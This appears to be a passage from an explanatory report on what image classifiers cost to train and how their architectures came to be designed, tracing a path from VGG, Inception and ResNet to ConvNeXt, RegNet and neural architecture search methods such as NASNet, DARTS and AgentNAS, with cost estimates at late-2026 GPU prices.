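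A more careful method, five-fold cross-validation, divides the images into five parts. It trains five networks for every combination of settings, keeping back a different part each time, and averages their scores. A search with 50 trials then takes 251 training runs. With only 100 medical images, this method shrank the gap between the score measured during tuning and the score on new images by about 0.11, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. With 3,000 images, the gap shrank by less than 0.02. The final classifiers were generally about as good with either method, so the extra computing mainly gave a more reliable estimate of how well they worked.

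To compare the methods fairly, Buturović repeated the searches with different samples of images and different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices. Each medical comparison covered 25 combinations of sample and seed. Across all the datasets and methods, there were roughly 115,000 training runs, and one home-built computer with a single RTX 5090 GPU finished them in several weeks. Each run was short because the datasets were small and the networks were pretrained. Training ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet 51 times would cost $1,000 to $1,500, and 251 times would cost $5,000 to $7,500.

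Builders can reduce this cost by stopping poor trials early or tuning on a subset of the images. Better training algorithms may also help. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* reports on AlgoPerf, a contest that compares such algorithms on fixed hardware. One of its two categories allowed no tuning for individual tasks. The winner in that category, based on a method called Schedule Free AdamW, performed better than earlier algorithms that need no such tuning.

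Researchers also need repeated runs to tell a real improvement from luck. On CIFAR-10, accuracy typically varies by about 0.14 percentage points between runs that differ only in their random seed. Jordan calculated that confirming an improvement of 0.02 points takes 133 runs on average. Those runs take 11 hours of GPU time with a standard five-minute ResNet-18 run, but about seven minutes with Jordan's fast program. Someone who only wants a usable classifier can ignore differences this small.

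Finding a record-setting program takes far more computing than running it once. Halfway through the search that led to its 1.83-second program, Claude Fable 5 still had about 25 hours of GPU time left, enough for about 50,000 runs of that length. Searching automatically for a new architecture can add even more computing.

Storage is a small expense for most image projects. ImageNet-1k is about 150 gigabytes, which would cost $15 a month at 10 cents per gigabyte. Staff time costs much more. Teams of engineers worked on the contest entries from Google, Intel and NVIDIA, and the results don't include their wages. At an assumed $50 an hour, two weeks of one person's work costs $4,000, more than a hundred times the price of the ResNet-50 run.

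Beginners also lack the experience to tell whether a run is going well. In Weights & Biases' *I trained on ImageNet for the first time here's what I learnt*, a newcomer describes spending about $376 on a single 47-hour run on four V100 GPUs. Accuracy was only 2% for the first ten epochs, and the newcomer could not tell whether this was normal because research papers seldom show the whole training curve. Stopping the run would have wasted the money already spent, but continuing would have wasted more if the program was faulty.

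### What university researchers could afford in 2024

For three weeks in April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academic AI researchers about the computing they could use for a single project. Fifty people at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students. They typically had one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and some of the better-equipped respondents had them for weeks. Only 10% had access to H100s, then NVIDIA's newest data-centre chips.

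About 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, so even for a $25 run they had to use their institution's machines, which were often crowded. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a GPU, and 41% couldn't combine several machines for one run. Two thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower. Access varied widely between institutions. One liberal arts college had four RTX 3090 gaming cards in a single desktop computer, while Switzerland's universities were soon to share 10,000 H100 GPUs.

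The researchers recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, so the small sample probably overrepresents people with a strong interest in GPUs. It also doesn't show what researchers can use in late 2026.

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long several large models would take to train on such equipment. One was a ConvNeXt with 390 million parameters, trained on ImageNet's larger collection. The run processes 1.28 billion images, counting repeats, which is 11 times as many as the ResNet-50 run, and each image requires far more arithmetic. The machine prices below combine the team's September 2024 quotes for four GPUs and a server.

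| Four GPUs | Price of machine | Default settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $12,700 | 60 days | 49 days |
| A6000 | $26,700 | 68 days | 33 days |
| A100 | $83,500 | 60 days | 16 days |
| H100 | $127,500 | 25 days | 8 days |

With default settings, the A100s were no faster than gaming cards that cost less than a tenth as much per chip. The best settings included compiling the program and using slightly less precise arithmetic, which the chips can do much faster, and none changed the training recipe. To find them, the researchers spent a few hours on each pairing of model and machine, testing up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques. A lab that doesn't know about these options could wait two months for a run that should take 16 days.

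The researchers projected these times by timing a few training steps on random data and multiplying by the number of steps in a full run, so the estimates leave out failed runs, tuning and delays in loading real images. At November 2026 rental prices, the 16-day run on A100s and the eight-day run on H100s would each cost about $3,000, at least 100 times the price of the ResNet-50 run.

Universities buy machines because renting is expensive when the GPUs are in constant use. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, and the price of reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. At the median rental price in November 2026, $200,000 would rent eight A100s for about 18 months of continuous use. Buying can save a busy laboratory money, even after electricity and maintenance, but it makes little sense for someone who wants to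 train one classifier.

A typical respondent with access to four A100s could have trained ResNet-50 from scratch in a few hours. A full search with 51 runs would have taken five to eight days, which was possible for many respondents. Only those who could keep four A100s for more than two weeks could have trained the large ConvNeXt even once.

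## Why did good architectures need expert designers?

Anyone with $20 to $30 can now train ResNet-50, but only because four researchers at Microsoft designed its architecture in 2015. For most of the 2010s, no theory could predict which designs would work. Iandola (2016) wrote in the doctoral thesis *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* that design relied mainly on "human intuition and empirical experimentation".

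### What a designer chooses

The designer chooses the network's depth, which is the number of layers, and its width, which is the number of filters in each layer. Each filter produces one feature map, also called a channel, so a wider layer passes more channels to the next. The designer also chooses the filter sizes, where to downsample (shrink the feature maps), and where to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers in a workable range. The designer then decides how to connect the layers, since a layer can pass its output to several later layers as well as the next one.

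These choices interact because each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Iandola calculated the effects for Network-in-Network, a design with 12 convolutional layers. Enlarging the filters in one layer from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 multiplied the network's total arithmetic by 1.3. Removing an early pooling layer multiplied it by 3.8 without adding any weights, because every later convolutional layer then processed maps about four times as large. A designer who removes pooling to preserve fine detail may therefore have to make the network narrower or shallower to limit the arithmetic, and either change could lower its accuracy.

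Even a small set of options gives far too many designs to try. Suppose a network can have up to 16 convolutional layers, each with 64, 128, 256 or 512 filters, and everything else is fixed. The number of possible designs is

4 + 4² + 4³ + … + 4¹⁶ ≈ 5.7 billion

Training every network in this family would cost over $100 billion at $20 each. Iandola puts the number of networks at 30 billion, but the formula in the thesis, 5¹⁶, comes to 153 billion and counts many networks more than once. On any of these counts, designers could test only a tiny fraction of the networks, and their skill lay in guessing which ones to test.

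### VGG and small filters

AlexNet's first layer had filters of 11 × 11 pixels. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used 3 × 3 filters throughout and added more layers. Their networks are known as VGG, after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford.

A stack of three 3 × 3 layers covers the same 7 × 7 patch as one layer of 7 × 7 filters. If every layer has C input channels and C output channels, the stack has 3 × 3² × C² = 27C² weights, while the single layer has 49C². With 256 channels, that is 1.8 million weights instead of 3.2 million. The stack also applies ReLU three times instead of once, so it can represent more complicated patterns.

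When training and test images were the same size, going from 11 to 16 layers cut top-1 error from 29.6% to 27.0%, but a 19-layer version did no better, at 27.3%. Simonyan and Zisserman also replaced each pair of 3 × 3 layers in a 13-layer network with one 5 × 5 layer, which covers the same patch. Error rose by 7 points, so the extra depth was useful in itself.

Getting deep networks to train took some ingenuity. Badly chosen starting weights could stall the learning, so Simonyan and Zisserman trained the 11-layer network first and copied some of its layers into the deeper ones. After submitting the paper, they found that they could have skipped this step by choosing random starting weights with a method other researchers had published in 2010. Each network took two to three weeks to train on four GPUs, so not knowing about such a method was expensive.

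### Inception and cheap 1 × 1 filters

VGG's 19-layer network had 144 million parameters, and widening such a network adds a lot of computation. Doubling the number of filters in two successive layers quadruples the arithmetic in the second, because it then has twice as many filters, each processing twice as many channels. Objects and their parts also come in many sizes, so one filter size may not suit them all.

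Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, addressed both problems with a building block called the Inception module. It applies 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters and max-pooling to the same input in parallel, then passes all the results on together. The module first reduces the number of channels with 1 × 1 filters so that the larger filters need less computation. Each 1 × 1 filter computes a weighted sum of the channels at a single position.

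The first module in their network receives 192 channels. Applying 32 filters of size 5 × 5 directly would take 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. The module first uses 16 filters of size 1 × 1 to reduce the 192 channels to 16, which takes 3,072 weights, and the 5 × 5 filters then need only 12,800. The total is 15,872 weights, about a tenth as many, and the number of arithmetic operations falls by the same factor.

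The full network, GoogLeNet, had 22 layers and a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. It won the 2014 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, ahead of VGG's 7.32%. However, the winning result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, each applied to 144 crops of every picture. One network applied to a single crop had a top-5 error of 10.07%.

GoogLeNet was also complicated. Its nine modules had six filter counts each, so the designers had to choose 54 numbers for the modules alone. They found that the exact numbers mattered relatively little, and doubted whether the theory that inspired the design explained its success. A later paper, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), attributes much of GoogLeNet's gain to the reduction in channels.

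### ResNet and skip connections

VGG had stopped improving at 19 layers, and He, Zhang and colleagues investigated why in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers, in which each layer feeds only the next. They then trained the same networks with skip connections, which carry a block's input around its layers and add it to their output. The table shows top-1 error on ImageNet.

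| Layers | Plain network | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The deeper plain network also had a higher error on its training images, so overfitting wasn't the cause. In principle, a 34-layer network can do anything an 18-layer one can, by copying the 18 layers and using the other 16 to pass their input along unchanged. But gradient descent didn't find that solution or any other as good, even with three times as many training steps. Kaiming He and colleagues called this the degradation problem.

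A block with a skip connection computes

y = x + F(x)

where x is the block's input, y is its output, and F is the function computed by the two or three layers inside it. If the best thing a block can do is leave its input alone, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. A plain block would have to learn weights that reproduce the input through several nonlinear layers. The addition needs no extra parameters and almost no arithmetic.

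Skip connections also help gradients reach the early layers. To find a weight's gradient, backpropagation multiplies together the slopes of all the blocks between that weight and the loss. If each block had one input and one output, adding a skip connection would change its slope from F′(x) to 1 + F′(x). If F′(x) were 0.1 in each of the 34-layer network's 16 blocks, the plain network's gradient would shrink by a factor of 10¹⁶, and the early layers would hardly learn. With skip connections, the product would be 1.1¹⁶, or about 4.6. Real blocks have many inputs and outputs, so their slopes are matrices, but the skip connection still gives the gradient a direct route back.

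It is less clear that this is why skip connections solved the degradation problem. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that gradients in deep plain networks become too small or too large. Kaiming He and his colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an "unlikely" cause in their experiments, because they had used batch normalisation and checked that the gradients stayed at a healthy size. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but left the question open. They also found that layers in trained ResNets generally had smaller outputs than those in plain networks, which fits the idea that each block only needs to make a small correction to its input.

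The degradation problem also appears in simpler networks. In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 in plain networks but only by 1.5 in residual ones. The 44-layer plain network needed a lower learning rate than the others, which may explain part of the difference.

With skip connections, He and colleagues trained a 152-layer network that reduced top-1 error to 21.43% and used less arithmetic than VGG's 19-layer network. An average of six ResNets won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. But more depth didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, a 1,202-layer network learned the training images almost perfectly, yet its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network.

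ResNet was also much easier to adapt than GoogLeNet. It followed two simple rules that He and colleagues took from VGG: layers with feature maps of the same size have the same number of filters, and the number of filters doubles when the height and width of the maps are halved.

### How much of the progress was architecture?

The two 34-layer networks had the same layers and training recipe, but only one had skip connections, so its 3.5-point lower error shows the effect of design alone. Many later papers introduced a new architecture and a better recipe together, then compared the result with an old network trained with the old recipe.

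Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, retrained ResNet-50 without changing its architecture and raised its top-1 accuracy from the original 75.3% to 80.4%. Their recipe used 600 epochs instead of 90, a different optimiser and loss, and stronger augmentation, including training images made by blending two pictures or pasting part of one into another. The run took 110 hours on four V100 GPUs, which would cost about $440 at November 2026 prices. A shorter recipe reached 78.1% in 15 hours, for about $60.

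The new recipe removed much of the apparent advantage of newer designs. SENet-154 had previously scored 81.3%, and a widely used version of ResNet-50, with less than a quarter as many parameters, had scored 76.1%. When Wightman and colleagues trained both with the 600-epoch recipe, the gap shrank from 5.2 points to 1.3. However, they had tuned the recipe for ResNet-50, so the second comparison probably favours ResNet-50.

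They then compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, using two training recipes, one tuned for each model, and showed that the choice of recipe can decide which architecture looks better.

| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

On a second test set, DeiT-S did better with its own recipe, but the two were almost level with the recipe for ResNet-50.

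Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, found a similar effect in a deeper network. A better training recipe raised ResNet-200's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture then raised it to 83.4%, so the recipe accounted for about three quarters of the gain. It was hard to find because the settings interacted. Training for 350 epochs instead of 90 initially lowered accuracy by 0.5 points through overfitting, and adding dropout later lowered it by 0.3. Both helped only in combination with other changes. For example, reducing the weight decay after adding dropout raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Someone who tested each change alone and kept only those that helped immediately would have missed the best recipe.

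*A ConvNet for the 2020s* describes the steps that turned ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt. The researchers borrowed ideas from Swin, a vision transformer, but kept the network purely convolutional. The amount of arithmetic stayed roughly the same overall, though it varied between steps.

| Change | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its older recipe | 76.1% |
| Modern recipe with 300 epochs | 78.8% |
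| Put a larger share of the blocks in the third of four stages | 79.4% |
| Start by dividing the image into 4 × 4 patches | 79.5% |
| Filter each channel separately and widen the network | 80.5% |
| Make each block widest in the middle | 80.6% |
| Move the channel-by-channel filters to the start of the block | 79.9% |
| Enlarge those filters from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 | 80.6% |
| Replace ReLU with a smoother function | 80.6% |
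| Apply that function less often | 81.3% |
| Use fewer normalisation layers, of a different type | 81.5% |
| Downsample in separate layers | 82.0% |

The training recipe added 2.7 points of accuracy and the changes to the architecture added 3.2. No single design change added more than a point, and moving the filters temporarily lowered accuracy, although it reduced the computation needed for the larger filters. The last change made training fail until the researchers added normalisation wherever the feature maps changed size. Other teams had already studied each of these ideas separately, so the skill lay in finding a combination that worked.

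The recipe wasn't the best available for ResNet-50. Wightman and colleagues used a better one to train the network to 79.8% in the same number of epochs. Compared with that result, ConvNeXt's architecture added only 2.2 points. Across these comparisons, better recipes account for between just under half and about three quarters of the improvement over older ResNets. The comparisons don't measure the gains from the earlier moves from AlexNet to VGG and ResNet. Experts also developed the recipes, so the results change our view of what the expertise was used for more than our view of how much the field needed.

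### RegNet's simple rules

In *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues looked for rules that make networks good in general, rather than for one best network. They compared whole populations of designs, a method that builds on *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019).

The researchers started with networks made of ResNet-style blocks in four stages. They could vary four numbers in each stage: how many blocks it contained, how wide the blocks were, how much they narrowed in the middle, and how many channels each filter processed. Those 16 numbers allowed about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ designs. The researchers picked 500 at random, trained each for 10 epochs, and plotted the share of networks with an error below each value. They then added a rule, sampled 500 designs that followed it, and checked whether the new group was at least as good.

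| Rule added | Designs left |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Blocks narrow by the same ratio in every stage | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Filters process the same number of channels in every stage | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| No stage is narrower than the one before | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| No stage has fewer blocks than the one before | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Width grows roughly along a straight line | 3.0 × 10⁸ |

The first two rules made almost no difference to accuracy, so designers could stop worrying about those choices. The next two clearly improved the typical network. For the last rule, the researchers plotted the widths of the 20 best networks and noticed that they roughly followed a line:

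width of block j ≈ w₀ + w_a · j

Here w₀ is the starting width and w_a is the increase per block. The actual widths rise in steps because all the blocks in a stage have the same width. In the resulting family, called RegNet, trying about 32 random designs is likely to find a good one.

The sampled networks were small and the runs short, so training 500 of them took about as much arithmetic as training ResNet-50 five times. That would cost roughly $100 to $150 at the prices estimated earlier. A RegNet trained with the same recipe as ResNet-50, and using about the same arithmetic per image, had a top-1 error of 21.4%, compared with 23.2% for ResNet-50.

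The method still needed experts to choose the starting family of networks, study the results and think of rules to test. The rules may also depend on how the networks are trained. Radosavovic and colleagues found that filtering each channel separately and widening the middle of each block both made their networks worse, yet ConvNeXt uses both. ConvNeXt was trained for much longer and had other design changes, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Bello and colleagues warned against drawing design rules from short training runs, because in their full-length tests the best way to enlarge a network depended on the number of epochs.

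### Copying a published design

One could object that a good architecture needs an expert designer only once, because others can then reuse the design. Simonyan and Zisserman released their two best networks, and Wightman and colleagues released their training recipes and trained weights through timm, a free software library. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reduces two of RegNet's main findings to the rules that width and depth should both increase from stage to stage.

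The objection is largely right for someone training a classifier on ordinary photographs. They can download a standard architecture such as ResNet, without repeating the experiments behind it, and change the number of outputs to match the new categories. This change has little effect on the rest of the network. In Iandola's example, going from 1,000 categories to 4,000 increased the total arithmetic by only 10%.

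A published training recipe is harder to reuse than a published architecture. The 600-epoch recipe that helped ResNet-50 so much lowered the accuracy of another network, EfficientNet-B4, from 82.9% to 81.6%. Brigato and colleagues' tests on small datasets showed that settings also have to suit the dataset. A program can search for good settings, so the builder may need more computing instead of more expertise.

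Expert design remains valuable for frontier research and for products with tight limits on speed, memory or energy. Iandola argued that the right architecture depends on these limits as well as on accuracy. A network that runs well on a data-centre GPU may be too slow or too large for a camera.

### Unusual images

Standard designs transfer well between tasks that use ordinary photographs. When He and colleagues replaced VGG with a 101-layer ResNet in an object detector, its average precision on COCO rose from 21.2 to 27.2. But a better ImageNet score doesn't guarantee a similar gain elsewhere. Wightman and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracies differed by 4.3 points. The more accurate one scored only 0.7 points higher on a large set of plant and animal species and 0.2 points higher on car models, and the two tied on flowers.

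Researchers also use these architectures on data that look nothing like photographs. For example, *A Deep Neural Network Surrogate Modeling Benchmark for Temperature Field Prediction* (2021) uses VGG's 16-layer design to predict temperatures from the layout of heat sources. Such reuse shows that the designs have spread widely, but not that they are the best choice for the task.

Brigato and colleagues' benchmark is more informative because it included satellite images, skin lesions and medieval handwriting. Only Harmonic Networks, which use preset wave patterns, clearly beat ordinary training with tuned settings. A standard design was therefore a strong starting point, but a specialised one could still do better when labels were scarce.

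Images of an unusual size or type can also require changes to a standard network. ResNet's ImageNet version shrinks a 224 × 224 picture to a 7 × 7 grid before the final layers. The same steps would reduce a 32 × 32 picture to a single point, so He and colleagues used a different layout for CIFAR-10 that shrinks pictures only to an 8 × 8 grid. Satellite images with 13 bands of light need a first layer that accepts 13 channels instead of three.

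Shrinking a large retinal photograph to 224 × 224 pixels could erase the tiny bulges in blood vessels that doctors look for. Keeping more pixels preserves them but requires more computation. In Iandola's example, doubling the height and width of the input multiplied the arithmetic by 4.3. To choose the image size, a builder needs to know how small the important details are, and an eye doctor may be able to judge that better than a network designer.

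## Can automatic search replace the expert designer?

Neural architecture search is an attempt to automate the designer's trial and error. The best-known early search, in 2016, ran on 800 GPUs for weeks and still needed help from its makers. Ten years later, a search that started from a language model's designs cost about $37 and produced a network that beat an expert's on a standard image benchmark.

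### Space, strategy and estimate

A search has three parts, as Li and Talwalkar (2019) explain in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. The search space is the set of architectures the program can try. The search strategy determines which to try next. The performance estimate scores each candidate, most simply by training it in full and measuring its accuracy on validation images.

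Suppose a network has 12 layers, each layer performs one of six operations, and each can take its input from any combination of earlier layers. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) used this search space in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*. It contains

6¹² × 2⁶⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁹

networks, where 66 is the number of possible connections between an earlier layer and a later one. Fully training one candidate on CIFAR-10 took about four GPU-hours in tests that Li and Talwalkar cite, so the builder has to shrink the space, improve the strategy or find a cheaper estimate.

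### Zoph and Le's controller

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016), at Google Brain, used a small neural network, the controller, to design other networks one choice at a time. For each layer it picked a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and the earlier layers to connect to. A program then built that network, trained it for 50 epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and measured its accuracy on another 5,000.

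The controller's reward was the best accuracy from the last five epochs, cubed. Cubing exaggerates differences between good networks: accuracies of 90% and 95% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86. Backpropagation can't calculate how the reward would change if a filter were slightly taller, because the only options are whole sizes. Zoph and Le therefore used reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they lead to high rewards:

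θ ← θ + η · (R − b) · ∇ log P(design)

Here θ is the controller's weights, η is the learning rate, R is the reward, P(design) is the probability the controller gave the design, and b is a running average of earlier results. The update makes a design more probable if R is above b and less probable if R is below it.

A hundred copies of the controller each proposed eight networks, so 800 networks trained at once on 800 GPUs. The designs started with six layers and grew by two after every 1,600 networks. After 12,800 networks, Zoph and Le took the one with the best validation accuracy, tuned its training settings and trained it fully.

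The simplest version of the search produced a 15-layer network with an error of 5.50%. When the controller also had to choose how many pixels each filter moved at a time, the search space grew and the error rose to 6.01%. A third version reached 4.47%, but only after the researchers had fixed the positions of two pooling layers and grouped the other layers into blocks of three. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%.

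People therefore contributed a good deal to the 3.65% error rate, and DenseNet-BC, a network designed by hand, still did better at 3.46%. It saved parameters by using 1 × 1 filters, which Zoph and Le had not done. Their search came close to the best human designs but used an enormous amount of computing.

### From 22,400 GPU-days to four hours

Zoph and Le didn't report how long their search took. A follow-up paper, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* by Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), reports that the search used 800 GPUs for 28 days. That is 537,600 GPU-hours. At $1.06 an hour, the November 2026 median price for chips from before 2020, the search would cost about $570,000, though most of those chips are faster than the ones Google used.

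The follow-up paper mistakenly gives this total as "22,400 GPU-hours", which 800 GPUs would use in 28 hours. It also reports its own search, which used 500 GPUs for four days, as 2,000 GPU-hours instead of 2,000 GPU-days. Pham and colleagues, using slightly different figures for the second search, correctly give 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours. Comparing their total with the follow-up paper's total for the first search would wrongly suggest that the second search used more GPU time, when it used less than a tenth as much.

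Zoph and colleagues shortened the search by limiting what it had to design. They designed the overall network by hand as a stack of repeated modules, called cells, and searched only for the structure inside the cells. One kind of cell kept the size of the feature maps and the other halved it. They ran the search on CIFAR-10, then stacked more copies of the best cells to make a network for ImageNet, called NASNet. It reached 82.7% top-1 accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network, with 28% less arithmetic.

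Pham and colleagues made the performance estimate cheaper. Earlier searches trained each candidate from random weights, measured its accuracy and threw the weights away. Their method, ENAS, builds one large network that contains every candidate. Each operation has a single set of weights, and all the candidates that include the operation share it. The program alternates between two jobs:

- It goes through the training images once, picking a candidate for each batch and updating only the weights that candidate uses.
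- It then holds those weights fixed and trains the controller for about 2,000 steps, with accuracy on a batch of validation images as the reward.

At the end, the program scores several candidate networks with the shared weights and trains only the best one from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on one gaming graphics card.

Shared weights are a compromise between many candidate networks, so they can give a misleading estimate of how well any one network would perform. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing weights stops a candidate from reaching its best performance, and that training is not guaranteed to converge.

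A method called DARTS removed the controller as well. Instead of choosing one operation for a connection, it computes all of them and adds up the results:

output = Σ pₖ · fₖ(x)

where fₖ is the k-th operation and the shares pₖ sum to one. The shares can change smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust them along with the weights. The operations with the largest shares go into the final network. In *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours*, Dong and Yang (2019) sped this up with GDAS, which computes only one of eight operations at each step and so needs about an eighth of the time and memory per step. One search took under four hours on a V100, or about $4 at November 2026 prices.

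| Search | GPUs and time | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 800 for up to 28 days | up to 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet | 450 to 500 for 3 to 4 days | 1,350 to 2,000 | 2.65% |
| ENAS | 1 for under 16 hours | under 0.7 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 1 for a day | 1 | 2.76% |
| GDAS | 1 for under 4 hours | 0.17 | 2.82% |

The errors aren't fully comparable because the last four searches used cutout, a form of augmentation that blanks out a square of each training image. Without it, NASNet's error was 3.41%, so about three quarters of its improvement over Zoph and Le's network came from cutout. However, NASNet had less than a tenth as many parameters as theirs.

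The GPU-days also cover only a single search. Results vary with the random starting weights, so DARTS and GDAS each run four searches and keep the best cell. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the whole DARTS procedure, including the longer training used to pick the best cell, it took 10 GPU-days.

On ImageNet, the searches that used little computing, DARTS and GDAS, gained little over hand design. Dong and Yang compared networks that need fewer than 600 million multiply-adds per image, which suits mobile phones. ShuffleNet, designed by hand, had a top-1 error of 26.3%. DARTS had 26.9%, and the better of two GDAS networks had 26.0%. AmoebaNet-C did better, at 24.3%, but its search had taken 450 GPUs a week, or 3,150 GPU-days. All the searches used small images to find their cells, because searching directly on ImageNet took too much computing. Dong and Yang tried a direct search with GDAS, their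 own method, and didn't get good results.

### Random search nearly keeps up

A good search strategy should clearly beat picking architectures at random. Li and Talwalkar found that earlier papers had made this comparison too easy by trying only a few random networks. They gave random search about as much computing as DARTS, in the same search space. One version used early stopping. It trained each network for one epoch, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated the selection. Another version used shared weights, as ENAS does.

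| Method | GPU-days | Average CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random baseline, 24 networks | 4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping, over 700 networks | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |

The last two rows differ by seven of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Random search was less consistent, though. The version with shared weights averaged 2.92% over six separate runs.

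Rankings from short training runs could also be misleading. Of four DARTS cells, the one that ranked first after 100 epochs came last after 600. Li and Talwalkar couldn't check most published claims exactly, because none of the 12 search papers they examined from major conferences supplied all the code, settings and random seeds needed to repeat the work.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) extended the criticism. They ran eight search methods on five image datasets and compared each result with the average of eight random networks from the same search space, trained in the same way. The search did worse than the random average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, search gained at most 0.69 points over the random average, while switching from a basic training recipe to an elaborate one gained over 3 points.

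The DARTS search space contains hardly any bad networks. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random ones, and their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. When the researchers replaced the carefully chosen operations with a deliberately crude set, including 11 × 11 filters, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. The program had been searching over the operations, but nearly every network was good because of the arrangement of cells, which people had designed.

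Other searches relied on people in the same way. Zoph and colleagues picked their operations from those common in published networks and doubled the number of filters whenever the feature maps shrank, as hand-designed networks already did. Dong and Yang got a smaller and slightly more accurate network when they hand-designed the map-shrinking cell and searched only for the other one.

### What search can do in a wider space

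Automatic search has sometimes beaten random choice. Zoph and Le's controller clearly outperformed random search at designing networks for language, but they reported no such test for images. On CIFAR-10, Zoph and colleagues found random search only slightly worse than their controller, and took this as a sign that they had built a good search space.

The DARTS space is narrow, which also limits what the criticism proves. If the best of 214 networks is only half a point better than the average, even a perfect strategy can't gain much. Search could help more in a wider space, which would also contain many more poor networks.

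Search was useful in einspace, a 2024 method that allows many kinds of network, but mainly when experts had already supplied a good starting point. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists einspace's results on seven unusual classification tasks, using evolution, which repeatedly makes small changes to the better candidates. Starting from nothing, evolution beat random search on only three of the seven tasks. Starting from a mixture of existing networks, it won on all seven with half as many trials. On a task of identifying the language of encoded words, random search had an error of 12.99%, evolution from nothing 11.88%, and evolution from existing networks 2.08%.

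### AgentNAS

Jeong and colleagues, at a South Korean university, tested whether a language model could supply both the starting point and the search space. Their system, AgentNAS, mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

In the first phase, the model examines the data by running small programs, then proposes up to eight architectures at a time, writing the code and a training recipe for each. The system trains each network for 30% of the planned epochs, with a limit of one hour of GPU time, and shows the model the scores. The model summarises what worked and proposes more, for up to 160 trials. The system then trains the eight best networks in full and keeps the one with the best validation score.

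In the second phase, the model turns that network into a search space. It keeps the general plan, such as the depth and how the width grows, but divides the network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. That allows at most about 10¹⁸ combinations, roughly the size of the family RegNet's designers started from. Another slot adjusts the learning rate.

The third phase is an ordinary evolutionary search, with no language model. It keeps a population of 16 networks, picks five at random, changes one or two slots in the best of those, and trains the result. New networks replace the oldest ones, and the search runs for up to 160 further trials.

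Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, including ones using photographs, sound, heart signals and DNA. On 11 of them, it beat all the published results they compared it with. The table gives error rates for four classification tasks. The standard network is a Wide ResNet, and the expert designs were supplied with the benchmark.

| Task | Standard network | Expert design | Best earlier search | AgentNAS |
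|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 categories | 23.35% | 19.39% | 21.47% | 15.50% |
| The same photographs projected onto a sphere | 85.77% | 67.41% | 48.23% | 38.71% |
| Land cover from series of satellite images | 15.49% | 19.80% | 12.51% | 10.85% |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals | 6.78% | 8.73% | 6.37% | 8.04% |

The CIFAR-100 run cost about $37, with $9 going to the language model and $28 to 43 hours on a machine with eight RTX 2080 Ti gaming cards. The 17 main runs together cost $988, and each cost between $12 and $102. These prices depend on an unusually cheap rental rate of 65 cents an hour for the whole machine. Eight V100s at $0.99 an hour each would cost about $340 for 43 hours, though they would probably finish sooner. The total leaves out repeated runs, further experiments and the researchers' time.

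AgentNAS used more GPU time than weight sharing. Its CIFAR-100 search took 285 GPU-hours, while a search derived from DARTS had taken 9.5 on a V100. But 285 GPU-hours is about 12 GPU-days, roughly 1/1,900 of the GPU time Zoph and Le's search took.

### How much of the gain was better design?

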